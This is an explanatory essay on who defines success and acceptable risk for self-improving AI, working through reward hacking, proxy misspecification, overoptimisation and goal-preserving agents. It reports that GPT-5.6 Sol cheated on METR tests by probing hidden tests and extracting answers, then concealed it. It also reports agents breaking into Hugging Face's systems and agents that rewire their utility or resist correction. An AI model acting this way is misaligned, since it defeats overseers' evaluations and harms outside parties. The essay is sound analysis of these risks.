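# Who defines success and acceptable risk for self-improving AI systems

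## Optimising for a goal and choosing the goal

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces the idea to the mathematician Irving John Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine able to outdo people at every intellectual activity would also design better machines than people could, leading to an "intelligence explosion". AI companies now use their models to write code and run experiments for later models, but they disagree about how much of this counts as recursive self-improvement. According to a September 2026 explainer in Mint, some include any feedback from AI into model improvement, while others reserve the term for AI that pursues that improvement with full autonomy. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, uses the strict sense in *When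 AI builds itself*, where it describes a system that designs and develops its own successor and adds, "We are not there yet".

On either definition, somebody has to decide what "better" means. A search for improvements needs a score for ranking candidates, a list of things it may try, and some rule about danger. People can give a machine all of this in a few lines of text and have it find the best candidate, but its skill at doing so is no evidence that they chose the right score, list or rule. Optimising for a goal and choosing the goal are separate jobs, but they are easy to confuse in a small project, where one person may do both within an hour.

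### One search, four answers

Suppose an AI system may make one of three changes to a training run, the computation that produces a model. Change A saves 10% of the cost and carries a 0.1% chance of a serious failure. Change B saves 30% with a 1% chance, and change C saves 50% with a 5% chance. Each change's score is its saving minus λ times its risk, with both in percentage points. Here λ (lambda) is the number of points of saving needed to offset one more point of risk.

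| Change | Saving | Risk | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 10 | Score at λ = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.1 | 10 | 9 | 7 |
| B | 30 | 1 | 30 | 20 | 0 |
| C | 50 | 5 | 50 | 0 | −100 |

With λ at 0 the best change is C, with λ at 10 it is B, and with λ at 30 it is A. If λ is 0 but any change with a risk above 2% is ruled out, C is excluded and B is best, with a score of 30. All four cases use the same three changes and the same optimiser, the procedure that computes the scores and picks the highest. A more powerful optimiser would return the same four answers faster.

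The exchange rate λ is the cost of a serious failure, measured in training runs. If a failure would cost as much as ten runs, λ is 10, and each percentage point of risk cancels ten points of saving on average. Setting λ to 0 treats a failure as costing nothing. C is the best option if a failure costs less than 5 training runs, B if it costs between 5 and about 22, and A if it costs between about 22 and 100. Above 100, it is best to leave the run alone, if that is one of the available options. Better data about training runs would make the savings and risks in the table more precise, but it would not settle what cost to assign to a failure that harms people who get none of the saving.

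Two of the four set-ups lead to B, so someone who sees only that choice cannot tell which of the two rules the system was following. The difference shows only when the options change. A change D that saves 90% with a risk of 2.1% would score 69 at λ = 10 and win easily, but the 2% limit would rule it out no matter how much it saved. A change E that saves 29% with almost no risk would beat B by 29 to 20 at λ = 10. With only the limit in force, B would still win by 30 to 29, because risk below the limit doesn't affect the score.

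### The parts of a frame

The choices that people make before optimisation starts form its frame. It has five parts:

- the measure of success, S(x), which gives the gain from each candidate action x;
- the permitted actions, the list from which x may come;
- the risk limit, r, above which an action is out whatever it gains;
- the exchange rate between gain and risk, λ;
- the stopping rule, the condition under which the search ends or pauses.

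With R(x) for the risk of an action, the whole problem reads:

*Among the permitted actions x, maximise S(x) − λR(x) subject to R(x) ≤ r, until the stopping rule applies.*

The example had no stopping rule because the system acted only once. If the system continues and each round produces another change like B, with an independent 1% chance of serious failure, every round passes the 2% limit. But after ten rounds, the chance of at least one serious failure is about 9.6%. A limit applied to each change separately is no help in deciding whether to run an eleventh round.

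R(x) also involves a hidden choice. The 1% for change B is somebody's estimate of the chance of a "serious failure", and somebody had to define that term. It could mean a ruined training run or a model that breaks into other companies' computers. A 2% limit would be strict for the first and reckless for the second.

Changing one part of the frame while keeping the rest the same tends to redirect the search. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which describes how AI agents (models that act over many steps with tools) contribute to the company's own research, gives an example. In August 2026 OpenAI confined work on its new Astra model to higher-security environments, after early evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. Over the following week, the computing power used for models of Astra's class fell by 59.2% in the workloads that OpenAI analysed. Computing power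 for other models rose by 17.2%, enough to offset about 85% of the drop. OpenAI calls this pattern "consistent with substitution", and one week of data could not support a much stronger claim. The pattern also fits the formula, which would lead us to expect researchers to move to the best options still open to them when the list of permitted actions shrinks and the measure of success stays the same.

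### Bounded and open-ended self-improvement

A measure of success has no effect until something applies it. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a preprint that surveys 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026, calls whatever applies the measure an evaluator. An evaluator is any mechanism that turns a candidate into a signal of quality, such as a test suite, a proof checker, a trained model or a human rater. The preprint defines self-improvement as a system taking part in producing a version of itself or of its outputs that is better according to some evaluator.

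They then separate two kinds of self-improvement. Bounded self-improvement (they call it "bounded self-refinement") runs against a fixed evaluator outside the system, so it converges and people can check the result. In open-ended self-improvement, the system also changes the criteria or the machinery of improvement, so no fixed point remains outside it to measure progress by. A system that tries a thousand changes to the training run under the scoring rule above is bounded, however ingenious the changes. If it can also rewrite λ, it is open-ended. Starting from λ = 10, the easiest "improvement" is then to set λ to 0, which raises the top score from 20 to 50 and changes the choice from B to C, with five times the risk.

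Chen and colleagues classify the literature by what the system improves (its behaviour in use, its trained policy, its evaluator, or the research process itself) and by who validates the improvement (a person who reviews each change, a person who audits an automatic signal, or nobody). Nearly all of the 1,250 papers study bounded self-improvement, mostly with a person auditing. Few concern systems that rewrite their own evaluator with no human review. This is mildly reassuring about published research but is weak evidence about the companies at the frontier, since, as Chen and colleagues point out, outsiders see only what those companies choose to publish. The counts are also rough, because capped search queries shaped the sample and a single annotator classified the papers.

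Both axes of the grid also take the objective as given, a limitation that Chen and colleagues acknowledge. They name a failure that the grid therefore misses, "frame lock-in", in which a loop stays honest, stable and well grounded while it optimises an objective that is no longer worth optimising. Frame lock-in can only be noticed from a standpoint outside the loop's own criteria, whereas other failures, such as a model rewarding its own confident mistakes or producing increasingly similar outputs, leave traces in quantities that the loop already tracks. Chen and colleagues had to assemble the evidence for frame lock-in from papers on other subjects.

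One system in their survey, A-Evolve-Training, corrected for a faulty measure of progress without having to judge the goal itself. It ran the whole post-training (the tuning that follows main training) of a mid-sized language model for four rounds over several weeks, with no person in the loop. Midway, it detected that candidates were setting records on its internal metric without improving on the external target. It revised its search policy and from then on treated a high score on that metric as evidence against a candidate. But people had specified the objective and the space of possible changes, and the system never had to decide whether that objective deserved weeks of computing.

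Chen and colleagues divide setting a research direction into two parts. The first, judging a direction that someone has already proposed, can be tested, and AI systems have done poorly in early tests. SoundnessBench, which pairs 1,099 research proposals with conference reviewers' soundness scores, found twelve leading models too optimistic to serve as a first filter on their own. The second part, deciding which questions to consider at all and noticing when one that still scores well has become outdated, has no benchmark. Their survey outlines one that researchers could build today, which would give a system a deliberately outdated objective and grade it on whether it notices.

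### Weak and strong recursion

In November 2026, Dean Ball, a policy writer who works at OpenAI, drew another distinction, between weak and strong recursion, in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. He noted there that the views were his own. In weak recursion, a technology is a key input to making more and better versions of itself. For example, ironworkers used iron tools to make more iron, and railways carried the material for further railways. In strong recursion, a technology can plan and execute the development of its successor autonomously. Ball wrote that, as far as anyone knows, this has never happened. He wants laws against handing AI companies over to AI, but he opposes a ban on using AI to improve AI, partly because safety research depends on the same practice.

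Ball was responding to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), in which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on "well-specified tasks" at around twice their earlier rate. Ball wondered who specified the tasks. He suspected that human researchers very often did, working from objectives set by managers and executives, and in that case the finding points to weak recursion. The public evidence mostly fits his suspicion. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that human researchers remain in control and use the models largely as research assistants, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. Anthropic counts Claude as leading 26% of its research, but even that work starts from what Mint quotes as "a high-level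 prompt" and continues under human supervision. Still, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and Ball's employer has a stake in the answer.

People and AI systems can also share the work of specifying success. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, a post by the pseudonymous blogger invertedpassion (2026), describes how data companies hire experts to create training tasks for AI. An expert in cross-border buyouts, for example, might design a simulated workplace, a task and the criteria for success. AI laboratories buy such packages by the thousand. According to the post, agents are beginning to speed up every part of this process. If they come to draft the success criteria too, executives could still choose the goals while models gradually take over defining, task by task, what counts as success in practice.

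Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, was more alarmed by the same study. She works at METR but was not involved in the project. She warned that if the acceleration compounds, naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Ball's distinction does not remove her concern about speed, because he grants that weak recursion could bring faster gains than any so far.

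Ball distinguishes strong from weak recursion by who plans and carries out the work. Whether recursion is bounded or open-ended depends on whether the system can change the measure of success. An AI system that designed its successor alone, against a test that people wrote and it could not alter, would be an example of strong but bounded recursion. Recursion would be weak but open-ended if a company kept people involved throughout but let its models rewrite the criteria used to train the next model. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Jack Clark, who heads Anthropic's in-house institute, predicted that by the end of 2028 there will more likely than not be a system that could be told "Make a better version of yourself" and would do so autonomously. A person gives that order, but it contains no measure of success, exchange rate or risk limit, so the system would have to supply all three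 unless somebody had set them beforehand.

### Who sets the frame today

For now the companies describe this as work for people. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", by which it means a system that people direct and that can complete clearly specified pieces of research, some of which would take an experienced researcher several days. "People still set our research priorities", it wrote, adding that people also judge which ideas and results to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. In the terms of the formula, people keep the measure of success and the stopping rule. OpenAI also undertakes to respond, by slowing or stopping if necessary, if it finds that continuing would pose "an unacceptable safety risk". This is a risk limit, but OpenAI gives no value for r and decides for itself whether the limit has been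 reached.

OpenAI backs the claim with a breakdown of what its agents write. Between January and August 2026, their output grew in every category of research work, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of it. By mid-August the agents were putting in 3.1 workdays for every human workday, and people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI produced these figures itself and calls its measurements preliminary. The amount of text agents write is also a poor measure of who makes the decisions, because dropping a project takes only one sentence, and a researcher who picks from five ideas an agent proposed is limited to the agent's options.

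In *Built for broad benefit*, published in June 2026, OpenAI's chief executive and chief researcher called "deciding what is worth doing" a key long-term role for people (Altman and Pachocki, 2026). The Decoder contrasted the post with OpenAI's position in October 2025, when the company was still talking about full automation, and left open whether the reasons for the shift were technical or social. So whether people keep choosing the goals depends at least partly on company policy, which changed within eight months.

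## Why a written measure of success falls short of what people want

Even if people still choose the goals, they have to turn those goals into something a machine can score, and the score rarely captures everything they wanted. Researchers call this the specification problem.

### From a wish to a score

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) uses the example of a recommender system, which decides what videos or posts people see. Its designers care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Some of what they want is lost at each step between these goals and the finished system's behaviour.

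A written measure of success leaves out some of what people want, because nobody can list everything they care about, and some omissions only come to light when something goes wrong. More is lost when people try to measure what they wrote down. In one example, revenue is easy to count, engagement and diversity take more work to measure, and community well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers settle for revenue and engagement. Human judges don't close this gap, because they can only score what they see. In one early experiment, a robot hand learning from human feedback moved between the camera and a ball, so that it appeared to grasp the ball when it hadn't.

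A written measure of success is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want. A proxy can match what people want across ordinary behaviour and still fail under optimisation, because a search selects high scores wherever it finds them, including where the result is not what people want. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) mentions a boat in a racing game that circled to collect power-ups instead of following the track. It also mentions universities that rejected their best-qualified applicants to look more selective, so the problem is not limited to machines.

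This pattern is known as Goodhart's law. As *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts, Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control. Strathern later broadened this into the version people usually quote, that a measure stops working well once people aim at it. The law applies to AI benchmarks when developers train on public data that contains the test questions, or publish only their flattering results. The score then increasingly reflects the effort that went into raising it. But the law does not predict how much people could lose, or how soon.

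### The cost of leaving something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model a recommender in which revenue (A), engagement (B), diversity (C) and well-being (D) compete for limited attention and screen space. Total utility is A + B + C + D, and the limit is A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100, so each additional unit of an attribute uses up more of the limit than the one before.

Suppose that revenue and engagement start at 1 and that diversity and well-being start at 7, for a total of 16. The designers tell the system to maximise revenue plus engagement, and it moves resources evenly out of diversity and well-being. At first this is what the designers would have wanted, because the total rises to 20, the highest possible, when all four attributes reach 5. But revenue plus engagement is only 10 at that point, and the system can raise it to about 14.1 by reducing diversity and well-being to zero. The total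 is then also about 14.1, which is lower than at the start.

Losing 2 points out of 16 is no catastrophe. The damage stops there because, in this example, taking C or D below zero would free no more resources. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem concerns attributes that can go on falling. Name any level of utility, however low. If the floor of an omitted attribute is deep enough, then a system that fully optimises the proxy will push utility down to that level or below it. This is the sense in which the loss has no bound. The result needs several conditions:

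- Utility rises with every attribute, and so does the use of the shared resource, so at the limit more of one thing means less of another.
- The proxy rises with every attribute that it includes, and it omits at least one.
- Moving the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or worse than the level named. (Formally, for every utility level u, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u is compact.)
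- The system keeps going until the proxy can rise no further.

The compactness condition is the one to check in a real case. It holds, roughly, when returns diminish, so that a trade that is worthwhile at first eventually stops being worthwhile. If every extra unit of revenue were always worth twice the well-being it displaced, a system that maximised revenue would make people better off forever, but few things that people value work like that. The theorem holds for any method of optimisation, so a better optimiser is no protection. It describes the end of the process, but not the point at which utility starts to fall.

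Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study two remedies. One is to limit the system's impact by holding every omitted attribute at its starting level. Any rise in the proxy then raises utility, because nothing else has changed. But somebody has to make the system protect many things that nobody has written down. Protection can also rule out most of the benefit. In the example, diversity and well-being at 7 and the other two attributes at 1 already use the whole budget of 100, so a system that had to leave diversity and well-being alone could improve nothing.

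The other remedy is to let people update the proxy at regular intervals or switch the system off. This fails if the system is wasteful, because it could ruin well-being for a little more revenue between two checks, and the only safe policy would be never to start it. So Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume an efficient system, which reduces an omitted attribute only as far as doing so raises the proxy. People then choose the attributes with the highest sensitivity, meaning the utility gained per unit of resource. At the start of the example, the sensitivity is 1/2 for revenue and engagement and 1/14 for the other two, so A + B is the right proxy. When all four attributes reach 5, every sensitivity is 1/10, so A + B is no longer a good proxy and people should stop the system.

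Updating the proxy works only if the system changes the world slowly compared with the time people take to react. This requirement is awkward for self-improving AI, since much of its appeal is speed. Updating also assumes that the system won't interfere with the updates, which is doubtful for a system that can edit its own evaluator. If people can both limit impact and update the proxy, the process converges on the best possible state, but only if the assumptions behind both remedies hold. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) develops a parallel with law and economics, where people have long had to manage with contracts that can't cover every case.

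### How rarely a proxy is safe

Leaving something out of a measure isn't always dangerous. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom, no selection of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy while being worth less to the owner. If it rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which together are worth twice as much to the owner.

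They call a proxy hackable if it ranks some pair of policies (rules for choosing actions) in the opposite order from the true reward. The attic-and-bedroom proxy is unhackable only because the robot makes all-or-nothing choices. If the robot can also act at random, one possible policy is to clean the attic half the time and otherwise do nothing. The owner gets 0.5 on average from this policy and 1 from a policy of always cleaning just the kitchen. The proxy reverses that order, scoring the attic policy 0.5 and the kitchen policy 0.

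Skalse and colleagues prove that the same thing happens in general. If a system may use any policy, including random ones, then a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or gives every policy the same value. The argument is easiest for policies that can pick a plan at random and stick to it. The best and worst policies can be mixed by playing the best with probability q, and any other policy is worth the same as some mixture. If a policy matches the mixture with q = 0.6 by the true reward but the one with q = 0.4 by the proxy, then the mixture with q = 0.5 is worse than the policy by the true reward and better by the proxy, so the proxy is hackable. The proxy avoids this only if the two values of q agree for every policy, which makes the two rankings identical.

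Considering only policies that do nearly as well as possible on the proxy, or only those with almost no randomness, doesn't help. But if the list of policies is finite, some non-trivial unhackable proxy always exists. In the terms of the frame, this is a reason to keep the list of permitted actions short, although finding the safe proxy is a separate problem.

One misranked pair is enough to fail this very strict standard, even if no search would ever find that pair. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy may never be hacked in practice. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a looser definition, under which hacking occurs only if optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the starting policy, so imperfect proxies can pass. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) presents a later version of the idea of updating the proxy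 and proves that, under its assumptions, the repaired proxies pass this looser test.

Small errors in a measure of success can still have serious consequences. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent earns a large reward M for reaching its goal but then spends a very long time in an ordinary state. The proxy reward is correct everywhere except at an intermediate state on the way to the goal, where it gives a reward of M/20. If the time in the ordinary state is long enough, the agent gets the highest average proxy reward by staying in the intermediate state forever.

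### The overoptimisation curve

These theorems establish what can go wrong, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured it in language models. The paper studied reward models, which learn from comparisons to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Human labels are expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters labelled 100,000 pairs of answers in place of people. Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models on those labels, optimised answers to score well on the smaller models, and used the large model to measure how the "true" reward changed.

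The simplest form of optimisation they used was best-of-n, which means generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. To measure how far this moves a system from its starting policy, they used the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in true reward was close to

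*R(d) = d(α − βd)*

where α sets how fast the reward rises at first and β sets how strongly the proxy's errors pull it back as d grows.

With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the gain is 2.1 at d = 3, peaks at 2.5 at d = 5, falls back to 2.1 at d = 7 and reaches zero at d = 10. Beyond that, the system is worse than it was before optimisation. The proxy score keeps rising, so nobody can tell from it whether the search has reached d = 3 or d = 7. A frame therefore needs a stopping rule as well as a measure of success, and the stopping rule has to use information that the measure does not contain.

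Those values of α and β only illustrate the formula. With best-of-n, reaching d = 5 would take about 200 billion answers. Gao and colleagues fitted the curve on runs with up to 1,000 answers, then confirmed its predictions with up to 60,000, where d is about 3.2. For reinforcement learning, they fitted a different formula, d(α − β log d), in which the true reward again rises and then falls.

Gao and colleagues suggest a different mechanism for each term. Part of any high score is luck. Suppose the proxy is the true reward plus independent noise, and the reward and noise are normally distributed with equal variance. Then an answer that scores 4 points above average is, on average, only 2 points better. This shrinks the gains but can't make them negative, so it doesn't explain the fall. They mostly attribute the fall to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers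 were always better in that data, the reward model learns to score longer answers higher, and the search ends up with answers so long that extra length no longer improves them.

Larger reward models and more labels reduced the fall. The size of the policy, the model being optimised, mattered less. The larger of two policies gained less from optimisation and overoptimised about as much as the smaller one. Gao and colleagues also estimated the benefit of retraining the reward model on fresh labels during optimisation. If people do this at each of k stages, the final true reward under reinforcement learning should rise by βd log k, assuming α and β stay the same and the distances add together across stages.

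The models in these experiments were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and Gao and colleagues warned that their curve might no longer hold once models could do so.

### Work on the curve since 2022

Later work has made the claim about the shape of the curve more precise. An imperfect proxy need not produce a rise and a fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the counterexample of a proxy that is always too high by the same amount. It gets every value wrong but ranks all answers correctly, so selecting by it never causes a systematic decline. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, for best-of-n and some similar methods, a bounded true reward changes direction at most once as optimisation increases. A curve with at most one turn may have none, so the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) goes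 too far in calling the rise and fall "inevitable" for a broad class of such methods. The theorem is still useful for deciding when to stop, because once the true reward has risen and then started to fall, more optimisation of the same kind won't raise it again.

The point at which more optimisation stops helping depends on how much is known about people's preferences. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a limit on the achievable gain that grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the permitted KL divergence. More optimisation can help until K reaches log M, after which the data can't support any further gain and continuing risks a loss. The permitted divergence should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

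According to this law, extra labels bring steeply diminishing returns. In Aouad and colleagues' experiments, M went from 600 to 300,000, which raises √log M by only about 40%. The law fitted well, with R² between 0.95 and 0.99, though for the smallest reward models they couldn't distinguish it from one that used log M without the square root. They have not tested the law with human preferences. As in 2022, a large reward model took the place of people, this time one with 70 billion parameters.

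*Whether or Where?* (2026) offers a more direct way to decide when to stop. It uses an audit set, a group of answers whose true quality is known, to check whether the answers with the highest proxy scores are better. If they are not, the method limits n. Someone still has to judge the true quality of the answers in the audit set. Another approach combines several reward models, but *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes that in earlier experiments this reduced reward hacking without eliminating it.

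Research on self-improving systems often lacks an independent check of this kind. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. Only 60% reported results on tasks not used to select the improvements, and the figure was 45% in a smaller random sample that a person coded independently. The omission matters because a system can pass the tests used to select improvements without getting better at the intended task. In one study the paper cites, a model's own judge approved a growing share of its outputs while accuracy against hidden answers stayed the same. In a robotics study, new skills repeatedly passed their tests, but the robot never succeeded at the task they were for.

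### One set of runs, three results

Even with a good set of tasks, somebody has to decide what counts as a success. METR (2026) faced this question in June when it tried to measure the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer.

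| How METR treats cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts it as failure (its standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, though the model's behaviour is the same in every row. Counting cheating as failure makes the rules part of the task, which is reasonable for someone who wants to know how much work the model can do within them. Someone worried about what the model could do to a poorly secured computer might want to count at least some of the exploits as successes. Discarding the attempts, which looks neutral, left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

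METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in capabilities to judge that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says it didn't change any of its conclusions as a result.

Gao and colleagues' models were too weak for this kind of deliberate manipulation. It can also extend beyond the answers in a test. In July 2026, AI agents pursuing a test score in an OpenAI evaluation crossed limits that nobody had spelled out by breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

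### Can better models work out the rest?

One objection is that this argument applies only to crude optimisers. A capable language model can infer that someone who asks for cheaper training doesn't want broken security in exchange. As models get better at inferring intent, people should be able to leave more unsaid.

Some evidence supports this. Larger reward models and more labels reduced the losses that Gao and colleagues measured, and Skalse and colleagues wrote in 2022 that people had usually been able to avoid reward hacking in practice, with some care. Theory also gives a reason to expect improvement. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) analyses how an optimiser can cause a catastrophe when its objective is misspecified, and its proof depends on how much information the proxy carries about the true reward. A model trained on a large part of what people have written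 starts with much more of that information than a short formula contains.

None of this tests the objection directly, and the METR evaluation counts against it. GPT-5.6 Sol is far more capable than the models of 2022, yet it cheated at a record rate. When a task disallows a strategy, a model has little intent left to infer. METR also noted that the model concealed misbehaviour, which would be strange if it didn't know that people would object. So a model may understand what people want and still not do it. METR believes that the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, which suggests that careful specification is still worthwhile.

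Even a model that inferred everyone's intentions perfectly and always tried to act on them would need a rule for whose intentions to follow when people disagree. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model includes only one human, and they leave combining several people's preferences to future work. Suppose three people are choosing among the three changes to a training run, A, B and C, and judge a serious failure to be as bad as losing 3, 10 and 80 training runs respectively. By the earlier scoring rule, the first person should choose C, the second B and the third A. The average of their numbers is 31, which leads to A, while the median is 10, which leads to B. Even with the exact numbers, a model would still have to use the average, use the median or give a veto to whoever would suffer most from a failure, and the three people could well disagree about which of these is right.

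Training on pooled preferences settles conflicts between people's preferences without anybody deciding to. Aouad and colleagues use the standard Bradley–Terry model of preference data, in which there is a single true reward and conflicting labels are noise around it. If two-thirds of people prefer answer X to answer Y and one-third prefer Y, this model gives X a reward higher by log 2, about 0.7, on the usual scale. A system that picks the answer with the highest reward will choose X over Y every time, just as it would if everybody had agreed.

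## What happens when a system sets or edits its own measure of success

A system that tried to set its own measure of success would need some way to tell better measures from worse ones. That way of ranking measures is itself a measure, and the system would have to get it from somewhere.

### The regress

In the earlier example of three changes to a training run, A is the safest and saves the least, and C is the riskiest and saves the most. A system might have to choose between an exchange rate λ of 10, which leads it to pick B, and a λ of 30, which leads it to pick A. Scored at λ = 10, B gets 20 and A gets 9, so 10 looks like the better rate. Scored at λ = 30, A gets 7 and B gets 0, so 30 looks better. Other numbers would give the same kind of result, because a measure picks the option that scores highest by that measure, and no other measure's pick can score higher on it. To choose between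 the two rates, the system needs a third standard, and then someone can ask why it should use that one.

Such a chain of standards must end in something given, return to a standard it has already used, or go on forever. (Ancient sceptics made the same argument about reasons for belief.) An endless chain never produces a ranking. A circle does, but the ranking is worth little, since each rate in the example passes when judged by its own standard. A wider circle, in which the system adjusts many judgements until they fit together, is better, but the result still depends on the initial judgements, and there may be several stable results. So in practice some starting point has to be given, and in an AI system it comes from people, whether they write it down or leave it implicit in the training data.

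Under this argument, people could still supply a procedure for working out the ends instead of a fixed list. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this "indirect normativity" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The best-known version is coherent extrapolated volition, which Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. Roughly, the system should act on the wishes that humanity would share if people knew more, thought faster and were closer to who they wish they were. With this approach, the designers' own moral mistakes need not become permanent. But designers would still have to make choices that could greatly change how the system behaves: whose wishes count, how to extrapolate them, how much agreement is enough, and what to do when there isn't enough.

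Another reply is that a system can learn its measure of success from people, as language models already do when companies train them on human ratings. People still have to choose whose ratings to use, what counts as evidence of a preference, how to combine conflicting ratings, and when the learning stops.

Moral realists reply that some things are worth pursuing whatever anyone thinks, and many of them believe that reasoning can discover what these are. If they are right, the regress could end in a fact instead of a choice. A system would still need a method for recognising moral facts, and moral realists disagree about how to find them. Even a system that found them might not act on them. It could conclude that no saving justifies a risk to bystanders and go on maximising savings, because its conclusion has no effect on its scoring rule unless the design connects the two. People would have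 to decide whether to make that connection, and how sure the system must be before it overrides its instructions.

### Agents that keep their goals

One rigorous design for a self-rewriting system puts the given part in its axioms. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that starts with an ordinary problem solver and a search for proofs. Its axioms describe the hardware, the program's own code, whatever is known about the environment, and a utility function u, which people supply. The search pairs possible rewrites with attempted proofs until it proves a theorem of this form:

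*u(switch to the new code now) > u(keep the present code)*

The machine then runs the new code, which may replace any part of the software, including the proof search. Keeping the present code means continuing to search, so the theorem compares the rewrite with everything the search might find later. This is why Schmidhuber can call each rewrite globally optimal, not just better than the last version. A proof must also account for how the rewrite will affect all later rewrites. The machine therefore uses the same u to evaluate every level of self-improvement, without a separate measure for each.

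The machine may even rewrite its utility function, u, but only after proving that doing so is better under the current u. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) cites this conclusion and proves a related one, that an agent will not choose to modify its utility function if it modifies itself only when doing so strictly increases value as measured by its current function.

This safety requires the machine to forgo every improvement it cannot prove. In any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic, some true statements have no proof, and a machine with limited time will also fail to prove many that do have one. Schmidhuber isn't troubled by this because, he argues, people couldn't do much with an unprovable improvement either. But engineers routinely adopt changes after testing them, without proof, and so do the later systems named after the Gödel machine.

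Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) found in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that whether an agent without proofs keeps its goals depends on how it values the future. In their example, an agent plays chess through a text interface and discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, the maximum. Suppose, for illustration, good play earns 0.5 per move on average, careless play earns 0.1, and the agent discounts each later move by a factor of 0.9. A steady reward of r per move is then worth r/(1 − 0.9), or 10r.

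| Type of agent | Judges the future by | Expects its future moves to follow | Value of keeping its goal | Value of switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the utility function it will have | its present policy | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | its present utility function | its present policy | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | its present utility function | the policy it will have | 5 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent switches to the new utility function because it will then rate everything at the maximum. The ignorant agent expects to keep playing good chess even if its utility function changes, so it is indifferent and may switch by accident. Only the realistic agent foresees that it would have no reason to play well after the switch, so it keeps its goal. Everitt and colleagues prove general versions of all three results. To reliably keep its present goal, an agent must therefore judge the future by that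 goal and correctly predict how changing it would affect its own behaviour.

This is good news only if the original goal was right. If the designers made a mistake, a realistic agent will resist correction. An agent that is supposed to learn its goal from people may prefer to modify itself to stop learning, which is a problem for the second reply to the regress. But an agent that is unsure of its goal can have a reason to accept correction, as in the off-switch game, a simple model of a robot that decides whether to let a person switch it off.

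The theorem does not rule out that the chess agent could keep its utility function but alter the chess program to report wins that never happened. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating in METR's tests was closer to this than to a change of goal. Everitt and colleagues also assume that the environment doesn't react to an agent's modifications. This assumption fails if a company inspects its models to decide which ones to use. An agent might then best serve its present goal by changing that goal, or by appearing to change it.

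The proofs also assume perfect rationality. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) studies agents that sometimes choose the wrong action, have slightly wrong values, misunderstand their environment or discount the future at the wrong rate. It shows that self-modification can then make performance deteriorate exponentially and gradually misalign an agent that began aligned. As an illustration, if each rewrite preserves 99% of the value the original goal would have secured, 100 rewrites preserve about 37% and 500 preserve less than 1%. No single loss looks alarming, and if the goal itself is shifting, each version judges the next by a goal that has already changed. How quickly real systems drift is an empirical question.

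### Handing over the choice of direction

In *RSI-Env*, Qu, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when people specify less and less of the frame. They gave an AI agent up to thirty hours, in ten rounds, to improve itself. It began as a language model with 27 billion parameters in a minimal harness, the code around a model that turns it into an agent. The agent could rewrite the harness, create training data and retrain the model, and each new version took over the job of improving the agent.

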